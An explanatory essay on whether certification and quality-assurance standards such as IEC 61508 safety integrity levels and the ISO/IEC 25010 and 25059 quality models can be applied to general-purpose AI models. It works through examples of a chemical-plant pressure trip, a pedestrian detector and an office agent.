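# Can component-level quality assurance certify general-purpose AI models?

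## What does a certificate for a component claim?

Certification is a third party's written statement that an item meets stated requirements. An assessor with no stake in the sale checks a railway signal, a pressure sensor or an aircraft engine against a published standard and signs a document. Buyers and regulators then rely on the document instead of repeating the examination.

Engineers know how to certify parts that have one job. AI models are harder to certify, especially general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and whose developers do not fix their final use. The large language models behind chatbots are an example. Such a model usually reaches people as a component, which is a part that engineers specify, build and assess as a unit within a larger system. The system is the whole product in use: the model, its prompts, tools and filters, the other software around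 it, and the people who operate it. A general agent is a general-purpose model that has been given tools and a goal and chooses its own sequence of actions.

A certificate need not claim much under its official definition. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary, defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", which may be detailed or general. The requirement doesn't have to be demanding or concern safety. The vocabulary also classifies assessments by who performs them: the maker (first party), a buyer or user (second party), or somebody independent of the maker with no interest in using the item (third party). Only a third party can certify, and work by an outside consultant whom the maker hires and controls still counts as first-party. A certificate is also not a legal guarantee on its own, according to a note from the same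 vocabulary that appears in *Attestation*, a glossary entry from Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project.

### A shutdown that trips on high pressure

An example from a chemical plant illustrates the reasoning behind a component certificate. *Functional Safety*, a university text on protective electronics (Lundteigen, 2026), describes a tank that separates gas from liquid. About once a year, a control valve on the outlet closes when it should not, and pressure builds until the tank could explode. Engineers call a condition that can lead to harm a hazard. They protect against this one with a safety function, a specific action that a system must perform to control a specific hazard. A sensor measures the pressure, and a programmable controller compares the reading with a limit. If the reading exceeds the limit, the controller "trips" and closes a valve on the inlet.

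How reliable must the trip be? Lundteigen supposes that the plant can tolerate one such overpressure in 1,000 years, so the protection has to cut the yearly event by a factor of 1,000. A mechanical relief valve supplies a factor of 10. That leaves 100 for the automatic shutdown, which may therefore fail on no more than one demand in 100:

1 event per year × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 event in 1,000 years

The multiplication holds only if the two protections fail independently. The allowed failure rate then determines a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades in the standard IEC 61508. The SIL sets how reliably a safety function must work and how rigorously engineers must develop it.

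Next comes a written specification. For a similar trip on a reactor, Lundteigen gives sample entries: the shutdown must happen within 500 milliseconds, an invalid pressure signal must put the system into a predefined safe state, and the whole specification assumes valid measurements from certified sensors. The last entry limits what is guaranteed for the software, because someone else must guarantee that the measurements are valid.

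The evidence has to cover two kinds of failure. A random failure comes from physical wear or chance, and engineers can measure its rate across many identical parts. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in specification or design and recurs whenever the same conditions trigger it. If a programmer enters the wrong pressure limit, the trip will fail every time the pressure peaks between the right limit and the wrong one, and engineers could not have predicted this from records of past sensor breakdowns. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) points out that all software failures are systematic, and she considers it technically infeasible to measure them as if they were random. IEC 61508 therefore requires failure statistics for hardware and disciplined methods for software, such as restricted programming languages, reviews, staged testing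 and checked tools.

Independent firms such as the TÜV companies and Exida issue SIL certificates on this basis, usually to manufacturers, for products such as a safety controller. Engineers at the plant then build their trip from certified parts. The controller's certificate states that the controller is dependable enough to serve in a safety function up to a certain SIL, provided the plant installs, programs and maintains it as its safety manual directs. It does not establish that the tank is safe. Lundteigen warns that a perfectly reliable device can be the wrong device, because perhaps only one or two of the several ways to measure the liquid level in a vessel will measure it correctly.

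### Five conditions behind the claim

Take away any of five things and this reasoning stops working.

A certificate for a component needs a stated function. Khlaaf adopts a definition of failure as the inability to perform a required function within specified limits, so failures can't be counted until someone has stated the function. The official vocabulary likewise defines validating a claim as confirming that it is plausible "for a specific intended use or application". Even mature industries still make mistakes in stating the function. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure to build what the safety requirements called for. They trace all the accidents to the requirements themselves, or to the analysis of hazards and surroundings behind them. Their worst example is the Boeing 737 crashes involving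 MCAS, an automatic function that could push the nose down. Its designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor.

A certificate needs *a bounded domain*. Tests cover some conditions, and a certificate extends the results to others, which is reasonable only if those conditions resemble the tested ones. Plant engineers therefore write down the extremes of temperature, humidity and electromagnetic interference that their equipment will face. Designers of self-driving cars use the term operational design domain (ODD) for the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. Khlaaf gives the example of a car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather, which doesn't show that it is safe on city streets or in a storm. She adds that aviation authorities approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a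 "generic" vehicle.

A certificate needs *evidence strong enough for its claim*. One failure in 100 demands is a fairly mild target. For the gravest failures of an airliner, Bloomfield and Rushby cite the requirement that they should not occur in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. That target is many orders of magnitude stricter, and methods that suffice for the mild one do not suffice for it. Testing alone cannot provide the extra evidence. The IEC, which publishes IEC 61508, acknowledges in its basic guide (IEC, 2004) that programmable systems are usually too complex for anyone to test all their possible behaviour.

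It needs a rule for combining parts. In the tank example the rule was multiplication, which assumes independence. Most systems have no rule this simple, and *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) uses Concorde's tyres to show why. Engineers had specified how the tyres should behave on the aircraft in normal service, including their strength, their grip on a wet runway and the heat they give off once the wheels retract. They had specified no interface between the tyres and the fuel tanks in the wing, but a disintegrating tyre turned out to be able to puncture those tanks. The same tyre might not pose this danger on a different aircraft, so engineers could have found the hazard only by examining the tyre on Concorde.

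Rushby's remedy for software is assume-guarantee reasoning. The assessor examines each component on the assumption that its neighbouring components behave in certain ways, then checks that they do. For certification, the assumptions must also cover how each neighbour behaves after it has failed, and the assessor must show that one component's failure cannot cause a worse failure in a neighbouring component. A mechanism outside the components must also prevent a failed one from corrupting the others' memory or blocking their messages.

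Aviation authorities have been reluctant to go even this far. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. In *Compositional Certification*, a later set of slides, Rushby judges the exceptions for reusable software to be weak. The process industry uses certified controllers, but its practice differs less from aviation's than this suggests, because the plant's owner must still analyse the hazards, assign a level to each safety function and calculate the reliability of the whole chain from sensor to valve.

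Finally, it needs *stability under change*, because an assessor examined one version of an item in one setting. According to Lundteigen, engineers may have to return to the original hazard analysis if they change a pressure limit or replace a sensor with one that has a different measuring range. New firmware also needs a formal evaluation before anyone installs it.

The pressure trip can satisfy all five conditions. Its function can be stated in one sentence, and its engineers can describe the physical setting in which it operates. It is possible to gather enough evidence to show that it meets its failure target. It interacts with few other components, and its owner controls every change to it.

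### A pedestrian detector and an office agent

A detector trained for one model of car takes in camera images and marks the people in them, and other software decides whether to brake. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a pedestrian, even though the detector's job sounds as definite as the trip's. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how a learned component has a set of training examples in place of a written specification. No set can include every possible image, so the specification stays incomplete, and safety depends on the hope that the model will behave sensibly between the examples.

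The manufacturer can still limit the domain to daylight, dry roads and certain streets. The car must then recognise when it has left that domain, using sensors and learned components that make mistakes. Even inside the domain, it will meet objects that were not in its training images. Engineers can keep some objects out of the training data and measure how often the detector flags them as unfamiliar, but this measurement is sound only if those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the car will meet after deployment. The National Academies state that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. A system can also score well on a test for the wrong reason, as when one that told bears from dogs relied on the snow behind the bears.

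Combining the detector with other parts is less of a problem, because the manufacturer knows the camera, its mounting and the brakes, and can add a second kind of sensor to compensate for the first one's weaknesses. Stability is harder. New kinds of vehicle and clothing keep appearing on the road, so the National Academies want developers to continuously collect examples of them and retrain the model. Each retraining produces a model that the assessor has not seen. A certificate for the detector is therefore open to some doubt about the written function and more about the domain, the evidence and the updates, but these problems are all limited to detecting people on roads from one car.

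The third example is an office agent, a general-purpose model with access to a company's email, files and the web. A manager asks it to settle a dispute over an invoice, then a colleague asks it to tidy a shared folder. Its function depends on each request. The official vocabulary allows general requirements, so one could write "carry out the user's request without disclosing confidential material". An assessor would still have to decide, for each request, what the right action was and which material counted as confidential.

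The agent does not meet the other conditions either. Anyone who can email the company or publish a web page can give the agent input, so the company controls no boundary around the agent's environment. A success rate on one firm's invoices is little evidence of how well the agent will handle another firm's contracts. When the agent is combined with other components, its mistakes can spread to anything its permissions let it reach, much as the damage from the Concorde tyre spread. Rushby's engineers protect a component from a failed neighbour by checking the data that the neighbour supplies, but a mail server has no reason to reject a well-formed email addressed to the wrong person. The agent also changes whenever the developer updates the model, an administrator connects a new tool or somebody edits the standing instructions.

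Bloomfield and Rushby explain the difficulty by dividing the usual process of engineering a critical system into eight steps. The first five are to describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse the hazards, set safety requirements, and confirm that those requirements deal with the hazards. The maker of a general-purpose model can take hardly any of these steps, because the model may go into products that do not yet exist. The integrator, the organisation that builds a product around someone else's model, has to take them instead. With the office agent, even the integrator lacks information, because the user picks the task after the product has shipped. An integrator can partly make up for this by narrowing the product, for instance by letting the agent draft emails but leaving a person to send them. This changes the system but not the model, so it doesn't change what anyone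 can certify about the model on its own.

### Product, process and organisation

Certificates also differ in what they certify. In an older account of American aviation rules, the National Academies list separate requirements for the design of an aircraft type, the manufacturer's production quality control system, and the airworthiness of individual aircraft. Meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee meeting the others, because a manufacturer can build a sound design badly and a well-built aircraft can wear out.

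A product certificate covers an item, and may apply to a single batch or to continuing production. If production continues, the certifier usually returns to check. A process certificate covers how people work. In functional safety, for example, outside assessors often certify a company's programming tools and written procedures as well as the controller it sells. An organisation certificate covers a management system, which is how a company assigns responsibilities, reviews its risks and corrects its mistakes. UKAS, the British accreditation body, approves the firms that audit such systems. Khlaaf finds that people often confuse this management of an organisation's risks with the assessment of risks in a particular system.

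Evidence about the development process belongs in product certificates, because nobody can count systematic failures in advance and careful methods are the best available defence against them. This defence works for ordinary software because programmers determine what it does. Khlaaf observes that the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns. A flawless training procedure is therefore weaker evidence about a model than flawless programming is about a pressure trip. Bloomfield and Rushby compare general good practice in software to the quality of the metal in an aircraft part, which everyone expects but which doesn't remove the need to examine the hazards of the particular aircraft. They find that much of the discussion of AI assurance goes no further than general good practice.

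A company choosing an office agent may well find that the developer has a certificate for its management system. The certificate means that an auditor has confirmed that the developer follows certain procedures. The audit does not measure how often the agent will send a file to the wrong person.

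## Does the ISO 25010 software quality model fit a general-purpose model?

A contract or certificate for software needs agreed names for the properties it covers, because a bank and a hospital mean different things by "good" software. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC have published such names since 1991, when their standard ISO/IEC 9126 divided software quality into six characteristics. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) recounts how a larger family of standards, SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation), replaced it. The best-known standard in that family, ISO/IEC 25010, lists the quality characteristics of a product, such as reliability and security.

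### From a characteristic to a number

SQuaRE has separate groups of standards for naming characteristics, measuring them, writing requirements and carrying out an evaluation. Each characteristic has sub-characteristics, and each of those has one or more measures. Functional suitability, for example, is the capability of a product to provide functions that meet its users' needs, and one of its sub-characteristics is functional completeness. ISO (2026), in a January draft of the measurement standard ISO/IEC 25023, gives this formula for it:

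X = 1 − A/B

B is the number of specified functions, and A is the number of those that are missing. A payroll program with 18 of its 20 specified functions scores 0.9. Most SQuaRE measures also run from 0 to 1.

The draft sets no pass marks, because the right ones depend on the kind of software, its integrity level and its users' needs. The buyer and supplier have to set them. The draft also warns that a score is only as reliable as the tests and reviews used to produce it.

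Certifiers already work on this basis. AENOR's *ISO 25000* explains that the Spanish certifier relies on an accredited laboratory, AQCLab, to evaluate software products. AENOR certified version 4.4.4 of EvalCOMIX-FLOASS_MD, a University of Cádiz program, for one characteristic, functional suitability (AENOR, 2024). The certificate lasts three years and is valid only with the laboratory's evaluation report and AENOR's audit report. An earlier product, BitRRHH 1.0, scored 5 out of 5, according to *First ISO/IEC 25000 certificate on functional suitability*. The five-point scale must come from the certification scheme, since the ISO measures have no grades.

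### The 2023 editions

ISO (2023) lists nine characteristics in the second edition of ISO/IEC 25010. The 2011 edition had eight.

| Characteristic | What the product can do | Main changes from 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Provide functions that meet stated and implied needs | None in structure |
| Performance efficiency | Work within set limits of time and resources | None in structure |
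| Compatibility | Share data and surroundings with other products | None in structure |
| Interaction capability | Let users exchange information with it to complete a task | Replaces usability; inclusivity and user assistance replace accessibility; adds self-descriptiveness |
| Reliability | Perform specified functions without interruption or failure | Faultlessness replaces maturity |
| Security | Protect data and withstand attack | Adds resistance |
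| Maintainability | Accept modification without undue effort | None in structure |
| Flexibility | Adapt to new requirements or surroundings | Replaces portability; adds scalability |
| Safety | Avoid endangering people, property or the environment | New |

The 2011 edition also contained a model for quality in use, which concerns how a product affects people who use it in a particular setting. That model now has its own standard, ISO/IEC 25019. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019*, a summary for software architects, gives its three characteristics as beneficialness, freedom from risk and acceptability. The old model had five, including context coverage, which concerned how many of the required settings a product could cope with. ISO (2023) drops context coverage and treats the context of use as a prerequisite, so an assessor has to specify it before assessing quality in use, and again if it changes.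 Measures for the new characteristics are still unsettled. *Measurement and quantification of quality characteristics in quality-in-use* proposes some for beneficialness and notes that the existing measurement standard needs revision.

### The extension for AI systems

ISO/IEC 25059, published in June 2023, adapts these models to AI. It adds five sub-characteristics to the product model:

- user controllability, a user's ability to intervene in time;
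- intervenability, an operator's ability to step in before harm occurs;
- functional adaptability, the ability to learn from data or from earlier actions;
- transparency, the communication of suitable information about the system;
- robustness, the ability to stay correct in difficult conditions.

On the quality-in-use side it adds transparency again, and the mitigation of societal and ethical risk.

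It also amends functional correctness. An image classifier that mislabels one picture in fifty may be performing as its makers intended, whereas the same error rate in a payroll program would be a bug. In the draft that preceded publication, ISO (2022) explains that users must expect some errors from machine learning, so assessors should carefully measure both correctness and incorrectness. Whoever writes the requirements still decides how much error is acceptable.

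The quality model defines robustness more ambitiously, as the degree to which an AI system maintains its functional correctness "under any circumstances", which the 2022 draft extends to unfamiliar, invalid and hostile inputs. No finite test could establish this. ISO/IEC TS 25058, the accompanying evaluation guidance (ISO, 2024), recommends that assessors first measure robustness under normal operating conditions, within a bounded domain with clearly defined attributes, and then add stress tests with rare events and attacks. This is workable for a pedestrian detector restricted to certain roads, but an office agent that reads email from strangers has no comparably bounded domain.

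TS 25058 offers practical ways to assess correctness when nobody has a list of right answers. One is metamorphic testing, which checks relations between outputs. For example, an agent should choose the same meeting slot when the participants' names appear in a different order. Other options include expert panels, comparison with an existing system, simulation and field trials. The guidance on functional completeness is a single sentence that refers the assessor to the 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 25023 and its count of specified functions. TS 25058 sets no thresholds.

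Both documents are still being revised. National standards bodies voted on a second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 between December 2025 and March 2026. The draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025) from the European standards committee CEN, aligns the AI quality model with the 2023 standards and adds environmental sustainability and a separate model for AI services. ISO still listed it as a draft in June 2026, after voting had closed, and CEN has scheduled publication for July 2027. The revision of TS 25058 is further behind. In June ISO listed it as a newly registered project, with "measurement" added to its title and a plan to supply measures for AI systems.

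The published AI extension is based on the 2011 product model, which has no safety characteristic. The draft fixes this, but it keeps the same definition of robustness and still defines functional completeness in terms of specified tasks.

### Which measures stop working for machine learning

The difficulty was clear before general-purpose models became common. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019) reviews the quantities that SQuaRE assessors count, looking for any that learned components make useless.

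Their main finding is that counting "missing" functions makes little sense for a neural network. Programmers of ordinary software divide a product into functions, specify each one and then write it, so an assessor can count how many work. A neural network has only one large, fuzzy function, such as detecting every kind of object in a set of images, and it works most of the time.

As a remedy, Kuwajima and Ishikawa propose dividing the test data. For a pedestrian detector, experts would split the test images by type of pedestrian and by weather, and the assessor would treat each group as a small function with its own score. The test data must correspond to the written requirements, because a high score on whatever images were available does not measure completeness. Each score also needs an estimate of uncertainty, since the detector can succeed on one image and fail on a very similar one.

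Other measures failed because nobody had a suitable technique. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, and a neural network has only one, so every network gets the same score. Assessors could not tell how much a network depended on the components it had been trained alongside. They also could not estimate how long a modification would take, because training time was unknown until training finished.

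The paper then compared SQuaRE with the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI and proposed additions for privacy, unfair bias, human autonomy and human-machine collaboration. ISO/IEC 25059 partly covers these topics in its controllability and ethical-risk entries, but it did not adopt a method for splitting a fuzzy function into countable parts.

Splitting works for pedestrian detection because engineers know roughly which differences matter and the product has one purpose. Kuwajima and Ishikawa also assume that developers choose training data to represent the functions they want. But developers train general-purpose models on an enormous mixture of text, and nobody can derive a list of intended functions from it.

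### Scoring the bare model

Suppose an assessor tries to score the model inside the office agent before the company has given it instructions, tools or a mailbox. To measure functional completeness, the assessor needs B, the number of specified functions. Under the draft of ISO/IEC 25023, this number can come from a requirements specification, a design specification or a user manual, but none of these contains an agreed list of what the model is for. If B is zero, the measure is not applicable under the draft.

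The assessor could write a list of functions, but the score would then depend on the list. One assessor might take ten abilities that the developer advertises, such as summarising and translating, find all ten present and report a completeness of 1. Another might break office work into 400 tasks, find 60 that the model cannot do and report 1 − 60/400 = 0.85. Both would have applied the formula correctly to the same model.

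Functional correctness uses the same formula, with A as the number of incorrect functions and B as the number of functions "considered". The assessor may choose a set that suits a particular use, so they can always obtain a number, but it applies only to that set. Judging whether a function is correct also requires the objectives in a requirements specification. Functional accuracy is a simpler measure for a single function. In ISO's example, an image recogniser that gets 10 pictures out of 100 wrong scores 0.9. A benchmark score is a measurement of this kind. It is good evidence of how a model performs on the benchmark's own task, but much weaker evidence of how it performs on a different task, such as settling an invoice dispute.

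TS 25058 still includes context coverage, although the 2023 quality-in-use model dropped it. The measure divides the number of contexts with acceptable usability and risk by the number of distinct contexts that the requirements call for. A general-purpose model on its own might be used in a law firm, a school or a hospital, and no requirement limits it to any of them, so the measure has no fixed denominator. The 2023 standard doesn't solve this problem, because an assessor must specify the context before starting.

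### Scoring a product that only books meetings

An integrator now builds a product around the same model. The requirements specification lists ten functions: read colleagues' calendars, find a shared free slot, convert time zones, propose times, send invitations, reserve a room, add a video link, move a meeting, cancel a meeting, and pass unclear requests to a person. The figures that follow are invented for illustration. Room reservation is not ready, so functional completeness is

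1 − 1/10 = 0.90

For the other nine functions, the specification counts a function as correct if at least 98% of its test requests end with the right result. Eight functions pass. The ninth, moving a meeting, goes wrong in 12 of 200 test requests, so its functional accuracy is 1 − 12/200 = 0.94 and it fails. Functional correctness is therefore

1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89

The specification also names six contexts: meetings with colleagues, customers or job applicants, each within one time zone or across several. The product has acceptable usability and risk in all of them except meetings with customers across several time zones. Context completeness is

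5/6 ≈ 0.83

A second assessor with the same specification and tests should arrive at similar scores for a model that nobody could score in isolation, and the integrator can see what to repair.

The formula gives every function equal weight, so losing room reservation lowers the score as much as losing the ability to cancel. A meeting scheduled at the wrong hour and an invitation that exposes a confidential project to a customer each count as one failed test. Twelve errors in 200 requests are compatible with a true error rate of about 3% to 10%, which is why Kuwajima and Ishikawa wanted the uncertainty stated. Employees type their requests in ordinary language, so the 200 requests have to represent the many ways people ask to move a meeting.

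*Towards Quality Assessment of AI Systems* (Oviedo Lama, Guerrero Sosa and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the functional suitability of a real AI system using ISO/IEC 25059 and the SQuaRE evaluation process. The case study suggests that the method can work on an identified system, but it does not address a model whose uses are still open.

A developer could make the bare model scorable by publishing a list of, say, twenty supported functions. This would be a legitimate specification, and a certificate for those functions could be useful to a buyer who needs one of them. But most buyers want a general-purpose model for something that is not on such a list, and the certificate would not help them. The developer would also choose which functions are counted. If the meeting product's integrator deleted room reservation from its specification, completeness would rise from 0.90 to 1 without any improvement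 in the software. ISO's draft describes a version of this problem in a note to another measure, functional appropriateness, which says that a poor product can score well if the specification leaves out what users need.

### What can be measured without a purpose

Some properties of a bare model do not depend on its intended use. An assessor can fix the hardware, input length and number of simultaneous requests, then measure mean response time, peak memory use, energy use and requests completed per second. The results describe the model together with its hardware and serving software, so the assessor must record both, but does not need a list of functions the model should perform.

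Even within performance efficiency, some measures depend on a requirement. Mean response time can be measured without one, but response time adequacy is the proportion of responses that meet a specified limit, which somebody has to choose. In *AgentSLA*, Jouneaux and Cabot (2025) explain why the choice depends on the task. Programmers who use a model to complete code as they type need its first words quickly, whereas those who ask it to reorganise a program care how soon the whole answer is ready. Jouneaux and Cabot propose a language for writing service agreements between the providers and users of AI agents. Their sample agreement requires the first piece of output to arrive in less than one second, on average, over the last ten messages. A provider can promise this without knowing what the messages will be about.

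The definitions of functional suitability and reliability refer to stated needs or specified functions, and the definition of robustness refers to functional correctness, so all three depend on someone specifying what the model should do. Several proposed reliability metrics measure how consistently an agent repeats a success, but someone first has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as success.

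Other properties belong to the system around the model: user controllability, intervenability, accountability and recoverability. An assessor can examine these in the finished product but has little to examine in the model alone. For example, whether a manager can stop the office agent halfway through deleting a folder depends on the agent's permissions and controls, and whether the company can trace an email to the employee who asked for it depends on logging.

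### The case for a checklist

Defenders of the standard can reply that it was meant for more than grading. The scope of ISO/IEC 25059 includes providing a set of characteristics for checking whether requirements are complete, which does not need a denominator. A company that planned to judge its office agent only by tasks completed would find recoverability and intervenability on the list, and would have to consider how to restore a wrongly deleted file and who can halt the agent at night. This is a real benefit, because accidents often begin with a requirement that nobody wrote. Japan's guideline for machine-learning quality also builds on SQuaRE's vocabulary.

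A more recent scheme applies a similar idea directly to general-purpose models. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight fixed dimensions, including robustness, safety, oversight and efficiency, that an evaluator must consider for every language model, agent or multimodal system. The framework mainly assesses the deployable system, with its prompts, tools and guardrails. Evaluators place each dimension in a band from 0 to 4, or mark it "not applicable" if no suitable test exists, so that a missing measurement does not look like a failure. They can also add tests for a particular setting. The framework has no default formula for an overall score because the right weights depend on the use.

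Raza and colleagues set some fixed limits. If an agent takes unsafe actions in 20% or more of cases, its safety band drops to 0, so strong results on other safety tests can't hide a serious fault. But an unsafe-action rate just below 20% would be intolerable in most workplaces, and Raza and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to validate the framework in real deployments. A company would still have to set a limit suited to its own hazards.

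Jouneaux and Cabot find no consensus on what a quality model for AI software should contain. Of six earlier proposals based on ISO/IEC 25010, only two include sustainability, and two overlook explainability or accountability. Jouneaux and Cabot add autonomy, which none of the existing models covered, and output properties such as creativity and diversity, for which they know of no precise metric. A company can use such a quality model to find gaps in its requirements for an office agent, but it must still write the requirements before anyone can test the agent against them.

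## Can a safety integrity level be given to a learned model?

A quality model such as ISO 25010 leaves the pass mark to the buyer and the supplier. Under IEC 61508, engineers start from an accident they want to prevent and calculate how much protection it requires, which determines both a permitted failure rate and a set of development methods. When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, plants still relied on hard-wired relays for their safety functions, and many engineers doubted that they could trust software to shut down a plant. According to Lundteigen, they objected that software was less transparent than relays, that its faults could stay hidden for long periods, and that people could change it too easily. From the 1990s the industry looked for safe ways to use the new controllers, which led to the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. Critics of neural networks now make objections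 similar to those of the 1980s.

### From a hazard to a level

The analysis begins with the "equipment under control", which is the plant, machine or vehicle that could do harm. It leaves out safety systems because nobody yet knows which ones are needed. Specialists then go through the equipment section by section, combining a physical quantity with guide words such as "more", "less" or "reverse". For the gas-and-liquid tank, they consider "more pressure" and identify the outlet valve closing by mistake as a cause.

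Next, the company or its regulator decides how often such an event is tolerable. The expected frequency divided by the tolerable one gives the required risk reduction. A real analysis adds up every cause of the same accident. In Lundteigen's fuller version of the tank example, the automatic shutdown and the relief valve together bring the explosion down to once in 833 years, but the limit is once in 10,000. Engineers therefore add a second shutdown, which vents the tank to a flare and may fail on one demand in 20:

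1/833 × 1/20 ≈ 1 event in 16,700 years

In this calculation, analysts may credit the ordinary control system with reducing the risk by a factor of 10 at most, and they give it no credit if its own malfunction started the event.

The permitted failure probability then determines the safety integrity level:

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
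|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The low-demand column is for functions that have to act less than once a year on average. The other column is for functions that act more often or run all the time, such as the speed control of a driverless train. The tank's first shutdown may fail once in 100 demands, which is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, so engineers choose the stricter level, SIL 2. The second shutdown, which may fail once in 20 demands, is SIL 1.

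Some industries avoid SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate anything that reliable, but railways use it. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, cites the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking that keeps trains apart is SIL 4 and train door management is SIL 3.

A SIL always belongs to a safety function. The tank has one function at SIL 2 and another at SIL 1, and a single controller could serve both. A question about the SIL of a controller or a model is therefore incomplete unless it names the function and the hazard.

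### What the level demands

Each safety integrity level sets requirements for hardware, software and working methods as well as a failure probability, because an engineer cannot work out how to build a system from the probability alone.

For hardware, the standard limits how far a design may depend on a single device. The limit depends on how complex the device is and what share of its failures are either safe or caught by its own diagnostics. In Lundteigen's SIL 2 shutdown, that share is 85% for the pressure transmitter, which is too low for a complex device to work alone, so the designers must add a second transmitter. The controller's share is 95%, so it needs no duplicate. These rules apply even if the calculated failure probability is low enough, because manufacturers' failure rates can be optimistic.

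For systematic failures, the standard has tables that grade development techniques at each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". For example, certain automated checks of the program code have no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but are highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. The assessor must also be more independent at higher levels. According to CASS (2023), an assessment scheme for IEC 61508, the assessor must be at least another person at SIL 1, someone from another department at SIL 2, and another organisation at SIL 3 and 4.

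A component can have its own grade, called its systematic capability. The grade runs from 1 to 4 and expresses confidence that the component's developers have controlled systematic faults well enough for a function of the matching SIL, provided the component is used according to its safety manual. A "SIL 3 controller" is roughly a controller with a systematic capability of 3. If a component's capability is lower than the function's SIL, CASS requires the designers to combine it with other components until the combination reaches that SIL. So the useful question about a learned model is whether it could be given a systematic capability.

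Cars and aircraft have their own scales. The automotive standard ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Engineers assign them by considering how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid the harm. The aviation software standard DO-178C reverses the order, from level A for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe to level E for software with no effect on safety. On both scales, the level determines how rigorous software development must be but does not set an error rate for developers to measure.

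### The row on artificial intelligence

Part 3 of IEC 61508 includes a table of software architecture techniques. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, give one row as "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", marked "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. This row is the source of the common claim that the standard bans AI above SIL 1. It appears in the 2010 edition, which was still current in July 2026. Braband works for the signalling manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certifier TÜV Rheinland.

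Readers disagree about how much the row covers. *AI at work* (2021) reads it as applying to AI used for error correction, and notes that such AI is "neither recommended nor not recommended" at SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads it as covering AI in general. Lundteigen goes furthest and writes that the standard "does not permit" AI, although by her own explanation of the grade, engineers may still use a technique that is not recommended if they justify it.

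The wording favours the narrow reading. Part 7 of the standard, which explains the techniques, describes AI that forecasts and corrects faults in a running system. It even calls this very efficient, since the rules "might be derived directly from the specifications". This description fits earlier, rule-based programs. The next row, which has the same grades, covers systems that reconfigure themselves during operation. Braband and Schäbe infer that the drafters feared a control system that would respond unpredictably to its own faults. A neural network that recognises obstacles performs the function itself rather than correcting faults in a running system.

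But the narrow reading doesn't help a developer much, because a learned model must still meet the rest of the standard, including requirements that the software be correct against its specification, free of built-in design faults, understandable and predictable. Lundteigen finds each of these hard to satisfy with a trained model. For instance, nobody can review the learned function as they would review code.

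The railway sector has a similar dispute. Its software standard includes a table with a row for AI and machine learning. The working group drafting an amendment, *Railway Applications*, plans to explain that the table mainly concerns the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. That would make it easier to use a language model in preparing railway software, but it would not qualify the model to run the interlocking.

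### Can a wrong answer count as a random failure?

Braband and Schäbe argue that AI needs a safety integrity level (SIL) whenever its failure could hurt someone. The hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so the required level is the same for relays and neural networks, and only the method of assessment changes. They expect care robots and self-driving systems to need a SIL, and assistance systems normally not to need one if a person can always override them. Whether speech recognition needs one depends on what the system does with the recognised words.

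Their method gives the model a share of the failures that the standard allows for random causes. They illustrate it with a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured value. Suppose the values for "left" objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the classifier answers "right" for anything above a cut-off z. The probability of wrongly calling a "left" object "right" is

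α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a cut-off of 1.96 gives α = 0.025.

In practice the developers must estimate the mean and standard deviation from training samples, so they use pessimistic bounds for both and add the probability γ that either bound is wrong. A SIL 1 function may fail on up to one demand in 10. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the model:

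α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125 = 0.05

At SIL 4 the total allowance is 0.0001. Dividing it in the same way gives α = 0.000025 and moves the cut-off to about 4.06 standard deviations from the mean. Only one "left" object in 40,000 lies beyond that point, so a modest training sample would contain none. The claim would depend almost entirely on assuming that the values still follow a normal curve that far from the mean.

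Braband and Schäbe admit that the example is academic because it assumes the true distribution is known. They end by challenging other researchers to make a safety argument for any classifier trained on a set of two-dimensional points that an unknown rule has already sorted into two classes. A language model's input has vastly more dimensions than these points. Braband and Schäbe write that if nobody can make such an argument under assumptions that engineers can check, then at least some kinds of AI cannot be used for safety.

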